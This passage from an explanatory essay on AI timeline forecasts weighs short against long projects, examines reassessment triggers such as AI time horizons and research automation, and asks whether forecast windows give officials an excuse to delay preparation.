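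A rough calculation shows how much of this disagreement comes from the numbers. It compares a quick project with one that takes five years and is worthless if AI arrives first. The table shows how many times as valuable as the quick project the slow one must be, if it succeeds, to be the better choice. The last column counts early-arrival worlds three times as heavily, as a simple allowance for leverage.

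| Chance that AI arrives within five years | Without leverage | With leverage |
|---|---|---|
| 20% (Ord) | 1.25 times | 1.75 times |
| 50% (the reply) | 2 times | 4 times |

The two percentages are for different milestones, and transformative AI would probably come somewhat later than automated research, so the disagreement is smaller than it looks in the table. Ord says that a person's best option is often several times better than the second best, and guesses that a project taking five to ten years would remain the best choice about half the time. That guess is reasonable if the slow project has to be 1.75 times as good, but much harder to believe if it has to be four times as good.

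More recent forecasts support the reply. The November forecast by Lifland and colleagues puts the odds of top-expert-dominating AI arriving before 2028 at roughly even if there is no slowdown. If that is right, a five-year project that starts now will probably finish too late. People who expect a slowdown, or who give more weight to the expert panel's later dates, have a much better case for starting one.

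The claim that short-timeline work transfers well to a later date holds better for some kinds of work than for others. Better methods for testing AI would probably still be useful in 2035, but a law written around the products of today's three or four leading companies might not be. The reply acknowledges that its conclusion would be weaker if much of the work should aim to improve futures that avoid catastrophe, and if that work has more leverage when AI comes late.

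Ord and the reply also partly address different questions, since Ord mainly describes what a whole community should work on and the reply is about what most individuals should do. Both recommendations could be followed if seven people in ten worked on the early-arrival case and the other three on slow projects.

### Waiting for a trigger

Planners can also decide in advance what evidence would change the plan. In their RAND report, written in early 2026, Sarma and colleagues recommend concrete triggers for reassessment, such as AI completing software projects of several weeks on its own or substantially automating more than 50% of AI research. If either happened, planners should revise the assumptions behind longer timelines.

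Both triggers may be close. If the 50% time horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 months from November's 27 hours, it will reach two working weeks (80 hours) around May 2027. The estimated share of Anthropic's research that Claude leads reached 26% in August. Another six-month rise like the one before it would take that share past 50% in early 2027, although leading work may not be the same as substantially automating it. The second trigger also depends on figures that only the companies can produce.

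A trigger may leave too little time to act. At the same pace, the time horizon takes about 17 months to go from two working weeks to a working year. A government that needs three months to confirm the two-week horizon has 14 months left. Sarma and colleagues warn that unemployment insurance, retraining capacity and portable benefits need years of legislative and administrative work, so officials can't wait for layoffs to begin that work.

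At the current pace, a trigger that gives three years' notice of a one-year time horizon would have to come ten doublings earlier, at a horizon of about two hours. GPT-5 reached that level in August 2025. If the horizon doubled every seven months instead, the trigger would be about 57 hours, which AI hasn't reached yet. Anyone setting a trigger therefore needs to forecast the pace, and a planner who assumed the older seven-month pace would have set this one far too late.

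Sarma and colleagues also advise against using these indicators as automatic triggers for a response. AI has passed professional exams and many other difficult tests, but no single result has changed policy much. People find it hard to choose thresholds in advance and then disagree about what it means when AI passes them. But if a trigger only leads to another discussion, officials can lose most of the remaining time to it.

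As a compromise, officials can do the slow, cheap parts of the preparation now, such as drafting laws, hiring people who understand AI and agreeing on how to measure job losses. They can leave the expensive parts, such as paying larger benefits, until the trigger. Sarma and colleagues concede that many of the preparations they recommend won't be ready in time if the shortest timelines are right, and they take this as a reason to begin immediately with whatever is quickest.

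### Do windows excuse delay?

People who want governments to act may prefer a single early date, like the one in the title of *AI 2027*, because it is memorable and hard to ignore. If the forecast is instead a window that runs to 2041, an official who would rather do nothing can plan for 2041.

Some evidence supports this concern. Dieckmann, Gregory and colleagues (2017), in *Seeing What You Want to See*, found that people's motives and worldviews affected which values they thought were likely within an ambiguous range. Differences in numerical skill did not fully explain this. The effect was weaker when the researchers made the correct interpretation clear, and the European guidance reports that in one case a graph eliminated it. A window with a median and stated probabilities therefore gives people less room to choose the year they like than a bare "2028 to 2041" does.

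Ord expects some government ministers to make this mistake, and compares them to a mayor who hears that the volcano next to the town has a 20% chance of erupting next year. The mayor isn't entitled to assume it won't erupt just because the experts think it may not. Governments also can't wait until the date is clear. Ord thinks the uncertainty will probably last until transformative AI is almost here, when only the bluntest responses will be left.

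Officials can use a single date to justify delay just as easily as a window. An official who hears only that the median is 2047 can leave the problem to a successor, even though the same survey gives a 20% chance by 2031. An early date prompts action until it passes, and then people are less willing to listen to those who named it. The experiments on ranges measured trust and understanding, so they can't show whether a range or a single date prompts more action.

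Planners can avoid much of the problem by keeping the forecast and the deadline separate. The US government's 2030 encryption deadline, for example, gives staff a date to work towards but is not a prediction that a quantum computer will break current methods then. Whoever sets such a deadline should record which percentile of which forecast it came from, so that planners know whether to move it when the forecast changes.
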